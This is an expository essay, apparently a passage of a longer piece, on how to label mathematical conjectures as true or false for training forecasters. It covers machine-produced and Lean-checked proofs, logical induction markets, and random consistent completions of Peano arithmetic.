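A backtest can also be too small to show whether a forecaster does better than chance. Adamczewski and Bloom describe five conjectures that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled in Epoch AI's own attempts. The model proved three and refuted two, including a conjecture about sums that Erdős had posed in 1931. A forecaster who gave each conjecture, as worded, a 0.9 probability of being true would have an average loss of 0.98, worse than the 0.69 for answering 0.5 every time. If one of the two refuted conjectures had been true, the average loss would have been 0.54, and the forecaster would have looked better than chance.

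A backtest includes only conjectures that someone could solve soon after the cutoff, so a predictor might do well on them and badly on conjectures that stay open for a century. A much larger set would have the same problem if it contained only solved conjectures.

### Machine-produced proofs as labels

Machines now settle conjectures quickly enough to supply a useful number of labels, but not all of their proofs have been formally checked.

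| Source | Results | Formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own attempts at the 68 Erdős conjectures | 5 settled | all 5 in Lean |
| OpenAI's release of August 2026 | 10 advances | proofs formalised in Lean |
| OpenAI's release of October 2026 | 722 manuscripts | about 42% of the main results in Lean |

The labels from Epoch AI's attempts are the strongest. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the trusted Lean statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a complete recheck. Contributors to an open library had already written 50 of the 68 statements. A program translated the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who selected the problems, reviewed them. The base theory is Lean's own foundation, which is somewhat stronger than ZFC.

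A problem's label can still depend on its wording. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. A machine disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under a second, and it is still open under a third. The first version should be labeled 0, the second should be labeled 1, and the third should have no label.

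OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the mathematical arguments and the company helped formalise them in Lean. The October release is much larger and less thoroughly checked. The 42% figure comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which also reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof may contain errors.

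Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. If a builder has already based a label on a withdrawn proof, the right correction is to remove the label rather than reverse it, because a failed proof does not refute the claim.

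Until someone checks a proof, a soft label is more suitable than a 1. Let e be the chance that the proof is wrong and p the chance that the sentence is true even so. The label should then be

(1 − e) + e·p

With e = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the label is 0.975. But e can be far higher. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports on First Proof, an early 2026 test with ten unpublished research problems. AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and experts accepted only two. With e = 0.8 and the same p, the label would be 0.6. Newer models probably make fewer errors, so the builder needs a separate estimate of e for each model and type of problem.

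A Lean proof can support a label even if the accompanying paper is wrong or describes a different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's paper and Lean code give different arguments for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists as a mathematical object, but has kept its 1,147 pages private. A builder cannot check that proof and should leave the claim unlabelled for now.

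The choice of problems skews the sample even when every proof is correct. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that these were the results the company considered significant enough to publish. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. If so, it may have chosen those questions because it could answer them.

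Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures before any of the attempts, so the results include failures as well as successes. In the official test, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other models settled none. After further attempts with larger budgets, its total rose to five. On 56 of the other 63 conjectures, a total of 172 completed attempts failed. A builder who knows about these attempts can treat the unsolved conjectures as censored observations. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the set reflects one mathematician's taste. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might settle all seven.

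Other collections can produce only one kind of label. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks that ask for an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a program can check. A problem gets the label 1 if a machine finds the object, but it never gets the label 0, because no answer can pass the check when the object does not exist. One of these benchmarks comes with an estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

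When the task is to prove or refute a general claim, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Several of the best-known machine results of 2026 are refutations, including those of the unit distance conjecture in May and the Jacobian conjecture in July. Machines may settle false conjectures more readily than true ones, or surprising refutations may just attract more attention. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. With that list, a builder could track how many of the unsolved conjectures later turn out to be true.

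## Logical induction as learning from proofs alone

A builder who waits for proofs before scoring conjectures learns nothing from those that nobody settles. A logical inductor also learns only from proofs, but it assigns probabilities to unsettled sentences too, and each new proof can restrict the probabilities of sentences that nobody will ever settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines logical inductors and constructs a program that meets the definition.

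"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 0.3. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient betting program can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount.

### The parts of the market

Computation is divided into numbered rounds called days. A deductive process is a program that lists finitely many proved sentences each day and never withdraws any. On day n, for example, it could list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A second program, the market, sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day.

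A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day. The orders can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices. The time a trader takes to compute its orders on day n must be at most polynomial in n. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. It can profit from the gap without any information about whether the sentence is true.

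Most shares are in sentences that aren't yet settled, so their value is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every "world" that the proofs so far allow. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the deductive process's list true. These rules treat a sentence that starts with "for every" or "there is" as a single unit, so a plausible world may contain contradictions that only later theorems will expose.

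A trader's cash and shares have a definite total value in each world. The trader exploits the market if these values, across every day and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process lists this sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and would lose all of it in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, no such world is plausible, so every share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

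### A proof of "A or B" without a proof of either

The method also restricts the prices of sentences that never receive a label. Let A be "Goodstein's theorem is false" and B be "PA is consistent". PA proves that Goodstein's theorem implies the consistency of PA, so it proves "A or B", although it proves neither A nor B. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, the prices in a similar example by Garrabrant and colleagues, then one share of each costs 50 cents.

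| A | B | Value of the pair | Profit | Plausible after the proof of "A or B"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $2 | $1.50 | yes |
| true | false | $1 | $0.50 | yes |
| false | true | $1 | $0.50 | yes |
| false | false | $0 | −$0.50 | no |

The proof rules out the last row, so the pair is worth at least $1 in every remaining world. A trader that waits for the proof and then buys a pair every day gains at least 50 cents on each pair. So if the market is a logical inductor, the prices can't stay at 20 and 30 cents, and in the limit they must add up to at least $1.

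Neither share pays out in cash, because PA proves neither A nor B. In a market that paid only when a proof appeared, both shares would be worthless. Valuing the shares across plausible worlds avoids this.

However, the proof restricts only the total. Limiting prices of 0.2 and 0.8, or of 0.9 and 0.9, would both satisfy this restriction. If PA also proved that A and B are not both true, a trader could profit by selling pairs whenever they cost more than $1, so the total would have to be exactly $1. PA does not prove this, so the proof implies only that the consistency of PA must end up at least as probable as Goodstein's theorem.

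### How to set the prices

The prices have to take account of the traders' orders, but the orders depend on the prices. To see how the construction deals with this circularity, consider a single trader first. For any candidate list of prices, a program can work out the trader's orders and adjust the price of each sentence:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered

A result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. Sales count as negative orders. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjustment does too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either orders no shares, buys them at $1, or sells them at $0, none of which can make a profit in any world. The program searches for fractions close enough to such a list that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n,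 which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

The second step combines all polynomial-time traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and cancelling the orders of any program that exceeds its limit. The construction includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget of b dollars, and scales down any order that could take that copy's losses beyond b in a plausible world. On day n the combined trader adds up the orders of the first n traders, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the total possible loss to $2.

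If any one trader could exploit the market, so could the combined trader, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited and the other traders can lose only $2 between them. But the first step sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1 in total. So no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

A simplified case with one sentence and two traders shows how their views combine. At price p, a trader with weight 1/2 orders 0.7 − p shares, and a trader with weight 1/4 orders 0.4 − p. The price stays put when

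½(0.7 − p) + ¼(0.4 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.6, the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4. A trader that keeps losing runs out of money and stops affecting the price, while one that profits can place larger orders. This is how the market learns from proofs. (The continuity requirement also lets it price paradoxical sentences about its own prices.)

### Patterns the market learns before the proofs arrive

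To prove that logical inductors have a property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking it. For example, they prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and then rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6. It would gain at least 20 cents each time without holding more than one share.

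The provability induction theorem concerns a sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out one by one. The price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. For a sequence of refutable sentences, that price converges to 0.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the base theory has no general proof of this. Each sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program on that input. Even if the run takes until day 2^n, the market will price the sentence near 1 by day n, for large enough n. If it kept pricing these sentences too low, a trader could buy a share in one, wait for the proof, collect the profit and buy a share in another. A proof search that stopped on day n would leave nearly all of these sentences without a label.

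The market may have no way to predict which of the three outputs is correct. But the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must add up to nearly 1 on day n once n is large enough.

When there is no better pattern to find, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call a series of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that an efficient method can pick out, including methods that use the market's prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to p. For example, the sentences could say that certain extremely remote digits of π are 7s. Their prices approach 0.1 if those digits have no pattern that an efficient program can exploit, which nobody has proved.

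A logical inductor's prices must also obey the rules of probability in the limit, unlike the outputs of the algorithm for the Benford test. If the market later settles a claim about one of these digits, the claim's price moves from about 0.1 to 0 or 1.

### How delayed feedback limits learning

Slow proofs make it harder to tell whether prices are biased. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block claims that the same remote digit of π is even, and each block uses a different digit. Without a way to predict the digit, 0.5 is the right price for each sentence. But if the sentences in the block of 1,000 are true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the share of true sentences falls to 10% or less.

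For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the base theory settles, the average difference between price and truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, but it may move away in between, as it does in this example. The theorem on feedback guarantees that the average over certain days converges to 0, provided that an efficient program can work out the result for each of those days before the market has to set a price on the next one.

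The chosen days must come from an increasing sequence f(1), f(2), f(3), ..., with each f(n) larger than n and reasonably quick to compute. The time to settle the sentence for day f(n) must be at most a constant multiple of f(n + 1). Suppose the sentence for day m takes 2^m steps to settle. The chosen days could then be 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but the next would be day 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

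The spacing is necessary because unsettled bets count as possible losses. If a trader that notices a bias buys a share every day while waiting for results, and the waits keep growing, its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each result before betting again, it never has more than one bet at risk.

A related theorem covers prices on every day. It considers selections that give each sentence a weight, which is the size of the bet on it, and keep the total weight between day n and day f(n) below a fixed limit. If the share of true sentences tends to p under every efficient selection of this kind, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. The prices in the block example therefore approach 0.5, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits.

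These results do not guarantee accurate forecasts for a list of open conjectures. Nobody knows of a computable limit on how long such conjectures take to settle, and the theorems do not apply to independent sentences.

### Prices of independent sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues use the limiting prices of all sentences to define a probability distribution over completions of the base theory. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains the base theory and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. The probability that the completion contains a given sentence is that sentence's limiting price.

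By Gaifman's theorem, the limiting prices form a probability distribution if they meet three conditions. Theorems must have limiting price 1, refuted sentences must have limiting price 0, and if the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" must equal the sum of their limiting prices. If the limiting prices broke any of these conditions, a trader could wait until the relevant proof arrived and the prices had nearly settled, and then profit from the difference every day.

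Suppose, in the example about Goodstein's theorem, that the limiting prices are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for "A and B". The completions then divide as follows:

| Contents of the completion | Probability |
|---|---|
| Goodstein's theorem is false and PA is inconsistent | 0.3 |
| Goodstein's theorem is false and PA is consistent | 0.3 |
| Goodstein's theorem is true and PA is consistent | 0.4 |

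Only the last row agrees with the standard model, while the other two describe nonstandard models. A builder could give every sentence a 0/1 label by drawing a completion at random from such a distribution.

The limiting price of an independent sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. If the limit were 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and since no proof ever refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the limit from being 1.

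Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower limit for the price of any sentence that the theory does not refute. The limiting price is at least

C · 2^(−κ)

where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, in a coding where no program is the beginning of another, and C is a positive constant for the whole market. The limiting price of an unproved sentence is at most 1 minus this amount. If κ is 100, the lower limit is about C × 8 × 10^(−31), so for most purposes any price is allowed.

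The criterion may require little of the price of a true sentence, as the consistency of PA shows. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" converges to 1. But the price of "PA is consistent", which rules out such proofs of every length, must stay below 1 in the limit, and the criterion doesn't require it to be high. The limit could be 0.3, although the sentence is true in the standard model.

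If these prices were used as soft labels, the same price could mean different things for different statements. For a claim about an unsettled digit of π, a price of 0.1 can estimate how often similar claims are true. For an independent sentence, a limiting price of 0.1 is the total probability of the completions that contain it. The criterion does not determine this probability, so different logical inductors can give the same independent sentence different soft labels.

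### Objections and replies

Anyone using the prices as labels would need to know how long to wait for them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate this for every theorem, because such a program could be used to decide provability in PA, which is impossible. Suppose a program could name, for any theorem and any margin ε, a day after which the theorem's price always exceeds 1 − ε. Someone could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, and the second tries different margins and looks for a price of 1 − ε or less after the named day. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for some small enough margin.

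The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone set every price on day 23 to 0, the market would still be a logical inductor. The guarantee applies to the whole infinite series of prices, so a builder can't use it to judge whether the price on day 1,000 is a good label.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they did not design the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but resembles practical methods that combine many forecasters and reward the accurate ones. This is a reasonable defence of logical induction as a theory, but it does not make the prices usable as labels. Restricting the market to sentences already known to be provable or refutable would avoid the impossibility proof above, since a plain search eventually settles each one.

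Another objection is that the market depends on one base theory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that it does not explain why anyone should trust that theory, and that ideally a theory would earn trust by making money in the market. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems answer this in part:

- A market based on PA learns that ZFC has no short contradictions, if ZFC is consistent, where "short" can mean any computable length.
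- For a list of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can write out, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n converges to 1.
- Even a market based on pure logic gives all the axioms of ZFC together a positive limiting probability, if ZFC is consistent.
- If someone adds an axiom by taking conditional probabilities, the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

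Someone who trusts ZFC can therefore condition on its axioms, and the price of PA's consistency will then converge to 1. The market based on PA does not condition on those axioms by itself, and its price for PA's consistency never converges to 1, however long ZFC goes without a contradiction.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the market does not use the link between a property's instances and the claim that some number has the property, but the market does use it in one direction. The deductive process lists logical truths such as "if 5 has the property, then some number has it", so the limiting price of "some number has it" must be at least as high as the limiting price for 5. However, the limiting price of "one of the first n numbers has it" need not approach the limiting price of "some number has it" as n grows. For example, let the property be "this number codes a proof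 of 0 = 1 in PA". PA refutes the claim for each individual number, so the limiting price of "one of the first n numbers has it" is 0 for every n. But "some number has it" means that PA is inconsistent, and its limiting price is above 0.

These prices violate the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number has P" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first n numbers has P" as n grows. The objection identifies a real limitation, but any replacement must share it or give up either computability or coherence in the limit.

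### From the market to a trained network

The game market of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh builds on logical induction. It keeps the polynomial-time traders but does not rely on proofs. They also cite work by Caspar Oesterheld on decisions that depend on logical questions. In his examples, the payment depends on the answer, so the answer becomes available at a fixed time and independent sentences do not arise.

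A neural network that stops changing after training can't be a logical inductor for PA. Its output for each sentence would be the same every day and so would equal the limiting probability, which must be exactly 1 for every theorem and less than 1 for every other sentence. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable in PA by checking whether the output was 1, but no such program can exist. This argument doesn't apply to a network that keeps training as new proofs arrive, but with ordinary training on 0/1 labels, some polynomial-time trader might still be able to exploit its outputs.

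A builder could still use part of the method in training. Suppose the deductive process has listed "A or B", and the network outputs q_A for A and q_B for B. The builder could add the penalty

max(0, 1 − q_A − q_B)²

The penalty is 0.25 for outputs of 0.2 and 0.3, and zero once the outputs add up to at least 1. This gives the network a training signal for two sentences that have no labels. The signal is weak, though, because an output of 0.5 for every sentence satisfies all constraints of this kind, and also all constraints from proofs that two sentences are not both true. If a proof shows that exactly one of three sentences is true, a similar penalty would penalize outputs of 0.5 for all three, but not 1/3 for each.

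Labels for other sentences can make the constraints more informative. If a refutation gives A the label 0, the penalty pushes the output for B towards 1, which is correct because B then follows from "A or B". If A and B are both independent, neither will get such a label, and their outputs will depend on the network's starting point and its other training examples.

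## Labels from random consistent completions of a theory

Constraints from proofs barely restrict a network's outputs for two independent sentences. To give every sentence a definite label, a builder can instead choose a random consistent completion of the base theory, which contains each sentence or its negation. A sentence gets the label 1 if it is in the completion and 0 otherwise. Theorems therefore get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the labels never contradict one another. This also removes the bias of a limited proof search, which leaves some sentences unsettled. But a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic (PA) can contain false sentences, and no program can compute such a completion.

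### Building a completion

Lindenbaum's lemma states that every consistent theory has a completion. The construction starts with the base theory and goes through a numbered list of all sentences. It adds each sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise adds its negation. The result is consistent because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the kept sentences, so the contradiction would have appeared at some finite step.

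The labels depend on the order of the list. PA refutes neither "PA is consistent" nor "PA is inconsistent", so if either one is first on the list, it gets the label 1 and the other does not.

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) replaces the list with random draws. A grammar generates each sentence by choosing its symbols with fixed probabilities, so every sentence has some chance of appearing. The process keeps a sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, rejects it otherwise, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. Demski starts with no axioms, but the process could also start with the axioms of PA.

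Demski's first theorem is that these probabilities obey the standard rules of probability for sentences. The process can never reject a theorem, and every draw has a positive chance of producing it, so the process eventually draws and keeps it with probability 1. For the same reason, if the process has kept A, and A implies B, it will eventually keep B. Similar arguments give the other rules.

Nobody can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. The second theorem shows how to approximate the probability of a sentence A by repeated trials. In each trial, a computer draws sentences and spends t steps looking for a contradiction after each draw. If it finds one, it discards the newest sentence. The trial ends when the computer keeps A or its negation, and the next trial uses a larger t. The share of trials that end with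 A approaches the probability of A, because the search finds any given contradiction once t is large enough.

A builder cannot tell from this convergence when to stop. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that algorithms of this type have only weak guarantees for their finite approximations.

### How the sampling rule changes the labels

Suppose the base theory has one axiom, "A implies B", and the only sentences to label are A, B and their negations. There are three completions: both A and B are true, both are false, or only B is true. A program draws uniformly from A, not-A, B and not-B, and rejects any sentence that is inconsistent with the axiom and the sentences it has already accepted.

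- If it draws A first, A gets the label 1.
- If it draws not-A or not-B first, A gets the label 0.
- If it draws B first, A and not-A are still equally likely.

The probability that A gets the label 1 is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. If the three completions were equally likely, it would be 1/3.

Other reasonable rules give different probabilities. Jeremy Hahn describes a version of Demski's process in which the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length). If "not" adds one symbol, A and B are each twice as likely to be drawn as their negations, and A gets the label 1 with probability 5/9. If someone writes the same theory with a letter C for not-A, A becomes "not C" and its probability drops to 5/18.

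*maximize worst case bayes score* proposes choosing the probabilities that score best when an adversary picks the completion. If the score is log loss on A and B, the best probability for each is 1/2. Any other pair of probabilities does worse either when both sentences are true or when both are false.

| Rule | A gets the label 1 | B gets the label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three completions equally likely | 33% | 67% |
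| Uniform draws | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Shorter sentences more likely | 56% | 78% |
| The same, with C for not-A | 28% | 72% |
| Best score against an adversary | 50% | 50% |

A predictor trained on labels from many completions would learn how often each statement is labeled true under the builder's rule for choosing completions. These percentages are not evidence about whether A is true.

The builder must also decide whether to label the whole training set from one completion or draw a new one for each sentence. Separate draws can produce labels that contradict one another. If the draws are uniform, A would get 1 and B would get 0 about 14% of the time (3/8 × 3/8), although A implies B. A single completion prevents this, but then one false sentence in it can affect many labels.

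### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Demski, Benja Fallenstein and others later changed the process to draw random programs. Each program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the main advance was that certain infinite lists could now have positive probability.

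*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves that the modified process has a property called uniform coherence. Suppose a program can write out the sentences A_n, B_n and C_n for every n, and exactly one of the three is true each time. Then their approximate probabilities add up to nearly 1 when n is large. The proof uses another program, which prints "exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true" for every n and which the process has a positive chance of drawing. Logical inductors have a similar property.

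The modified process may still fail to learn a simple frequency. Suppose a new predicate S(n) records whether the nth flip of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time came up heads. After many flips, a good predictor would give the next flip about a 0.3 probability of heads. But a program that prints a guess for every flip is eliminated at its first mistake. After 100 flips, even programs that guess heads 30% of the time keep only about 2^(−88) of their original weight.

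Programs that make no guesses about the first 100 flips lose no weight. Such a program only has to specify where its guesses begin, so these programs have a weight of at least about 1/100², up to a constant factor. They therefore dominate the prediction for the next flip, although the earlier flips have not affected their guesses. This argument is only a sketch, because it does not rule out that programs that guess some of the flips could correct the prediction. If it is right, the process could have the same problem with remote digits of π, which look random.

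### Consistent labels can be false

Some completions of PA contain the false Σ1 sentence "PA is inconsistent". They also contain the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for each natural number n.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence and refutes every false Π1 sentence, so these always get the right label. But a false Σ1 sentence may get the label 1, and a true Π1 sentence may get 0. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, some completions contain the claim that it has a counterexample.

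A completion that contains one false sentence also contains others. PA can prove that if it is inconsistent, it proves every sentence. A completion that contains "PA is inconsistent" therefore labels every sentence of the form "PA proves S" as 1, including "PA proves that 4 is prime". It also labels Goodstein's theorem as 0, because the theorem implies the consistency of PA.

Adding the consistency of PA to the base theory removes this particular error, but the enlarged theory has the same problem with its own consistency. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, notes that PA has only one completion in which a "there is" sentence never holds while every one of its instances fails. That completion is the set of all true arithmetical sentences. (The Gaifman condition is a similar requirement for probabilities.)

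### Why no program can print a completion

Suppose a program could print the labels of some consistent completion of PA. Gödel's coding technique gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "the program gives S the label 0". If the program gives S the label 1, its steps can be turned into a proof of this in PA, so PA refutes S and the correct label is 0. If the program gives S the label 0, PA proves S in the same way and the correct label is 1. The program is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

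A program that may revise its labels can converge to a completion by running Lindenbaum's construction with a time limit on the search for contradictions and repeatedly raising the limit. Each label changes only finitely often. No such program converges to the truth for every Σ2 sentence, so consistent labels are easier to reach than true ones. Barmpalias and Wang (2022) note in *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* that a completion of PA need not contain enough usable information to solve the halting problem.

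Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved in 1956 that if a randomised program prints one particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then an ordinary program can print it too. The theorem does not cover tasks with many acceptable answers. For example, endless coin flips almost surely produce a sequence that no ordinary program can compute, although any particular sequence has probability 0. PA has infinitely many completions, so the theorem does not rule out a randomised program that prints one or another of them.

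Random choices can complete some theories that have no computable completion. Levin describes an artificial example that comes with an infinite list of pairs of axioms. Choosing one axiom at random from each pair completes the theory with probability 99%.

For PA, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that the probability of computing a completion from random coin flips is 0. A theorem Frank Stephan published in 2006 explains why. If a Martin-Löf random sequence can be used to compute a completion of PA, it can also be used to solve the halting problem. Coin flips produce a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1, but by de Leeuw's theorem they produce one that solves the halting problem with probability 0.

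Random sequences can still encode a completion if someone chooses them to fit each other. Barmpalias and Wang prove that if a completion can compute a random sequence that cannot compute the completion, then there is a second random sequence such that the two together encode the completion. Their construction needs the completion to build the second sequence, so it does not help anyone who lacks one.

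### A finite set of labels

A training set needs only finitely many labels, and a randomised program has a positive chance of producing a consistent set. There are 2^n ways to label n sentences. Let C be the number of these labellings consistent with PA, and let j be the smallest whole number with C ≤ 2^j. C is unknown, so the program guesses j at random. It then searches for contradictions, crossing out inconsistent labellings until at most 2^j remain, and picks one of the remaining labellings at random.

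If the guess is right, more than half of the remaining labellings are consistent. There are n + 1 possible values of j, so the overall chance of success is more than

1 / (2(n + 1))

For 1,000 sentences, the chance of success is about 1 in 2,000. If all 1,000 sentences are theorems, labeling each one by a separate coin flip would succeed with probability 2^(−1,000). Levin gives a chance of about 1/(n(log n)²) for a version that also has to guess the scale of n.

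The program lacks only the value of j, which takes about 20 bits to write down for a million sentences. Someone who knew j could run the program and get a consistent labelling more than half the time. But the program might have to cross out nearly 2^1,000,000 labellings and find very long proofs, so the practical obstacle for a training set of this size is computing time.

In practice, a program that builds a completion would stop looking for contradictions after a fixed time. Demski notes that such an approximation treats a sentence whose proof is too long to find the same as an unprovable one. The sentence's label then depends on the sampling rule. Suppose the training set contains the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" for one remote digit of π. If the program draws uniformly from these and their negations, and can detect that exactly one of the ten is true, each gets the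 label 1 with probability 1/10. If the set contains only "the digit is 7", the probability is 1/2. Demski also expects the approximate probability of a general claim to rise as the program confirms more instances, but not necessarily to approach 1.

A randomised program's chance of producing consistent labels must shrink towards 0 as the number of sentences grows. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) studies collections of infinite sequences for which a program can eventually recognise every beginning that no member has. The completions of PA form such a collection, and it is deep, which means that the chance of a randomised program printing the first n terms of some member has a computable upper bound that tends to 0 as n grows.

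Their proof that the completions of PA are deep, which follows Levin and Stephan, constructs a program that answers yes-or-no questions. Every completion has to agree with its answers, because PA can prove what the program outputs. The program combines all randomised programs into one mixture with a total weight of at most 1. It waits until labellings that agree with its answers so far have a combined weight of at least 2^(−k). It then takes an unanswered question, finds the answer with at least half of that weight, and gives the opposite answer. Each step rules out a weight of at least 2^(−k−1), so there can be at most 2^(k+1) steps. A batch of 2^(k+1) questions is therefore enough to push the weight on correct labellings below 2^(−k).

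### Levin's theorem and postulate

Levin asks whether any method at all, including human insight, could complete PA. His theorem uses mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two strings together instead of separately:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string or pair of strings. Running a program on x cannot increase the mutual information with y by more than a constant, and adding random bits is very unlikely to increase it by much.

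A completion of PA answers all n-bit yes-or-no questions about what a universal program outputs. Levin proves that these answers share nearly n bits of information with the beginning of a particular kind of sequence, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a random program halts. Random bits share n bits of information with such a sequence with a probability of only about 2^(−n), so a randomised program has at most roughly that chance of answering all the n-bit questions consistently.

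To extend this result from programs to the physical world, Levin adds what he calls the Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. The postulate is that

I(X : Y) < n + k + c

for some small constant c. Ω has a short definition, and every completion of PA shares infinitely much information with it. If the postulate holds, no physical process can produce a completion. This would rule out Gödel's hope of completing arithmetic through insight.

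Unlike Levin's theorem, the postulate is unproven. Levin supports it by arguing that complicated processes seem to reduce to deterministic and random steps, neither of which creates information about a mathematical sequence. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, and accepts that nobody can rule out an unexplained source of such information.

The postulate also forbids information that may be impossible to use. Bienvenu and Porter explain that Ω is random relative to some completions of PA, so no program can compute Ω from them. To extract the information that such a completion shares with Ω, someone would also need to know the complexity of the completion's initial segments. The postulate is therefore a stronger assumption than the claim that nobody can learn Ω from nature.

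Neither result rules out a consistent labelling of an ordinary training set. There are about a million 20-bit questions. For a training set of that size, Levin's theorem concerns only about 20 bits of information, and the constant c could easily be larger than that.

### Random axioms that are almost certainly true

Demski's process can keep false sentences because it checks only for contradictions. A more cautious builder could add random axioms that are very likely to be true. For example, they could flip a coin n times to get a string x, and add the axiom "no program shorter than n − 1,000 bits prints x". This axiom is false with probability less than 2^(−1,000), and PA cannot prove it if n is large enough.

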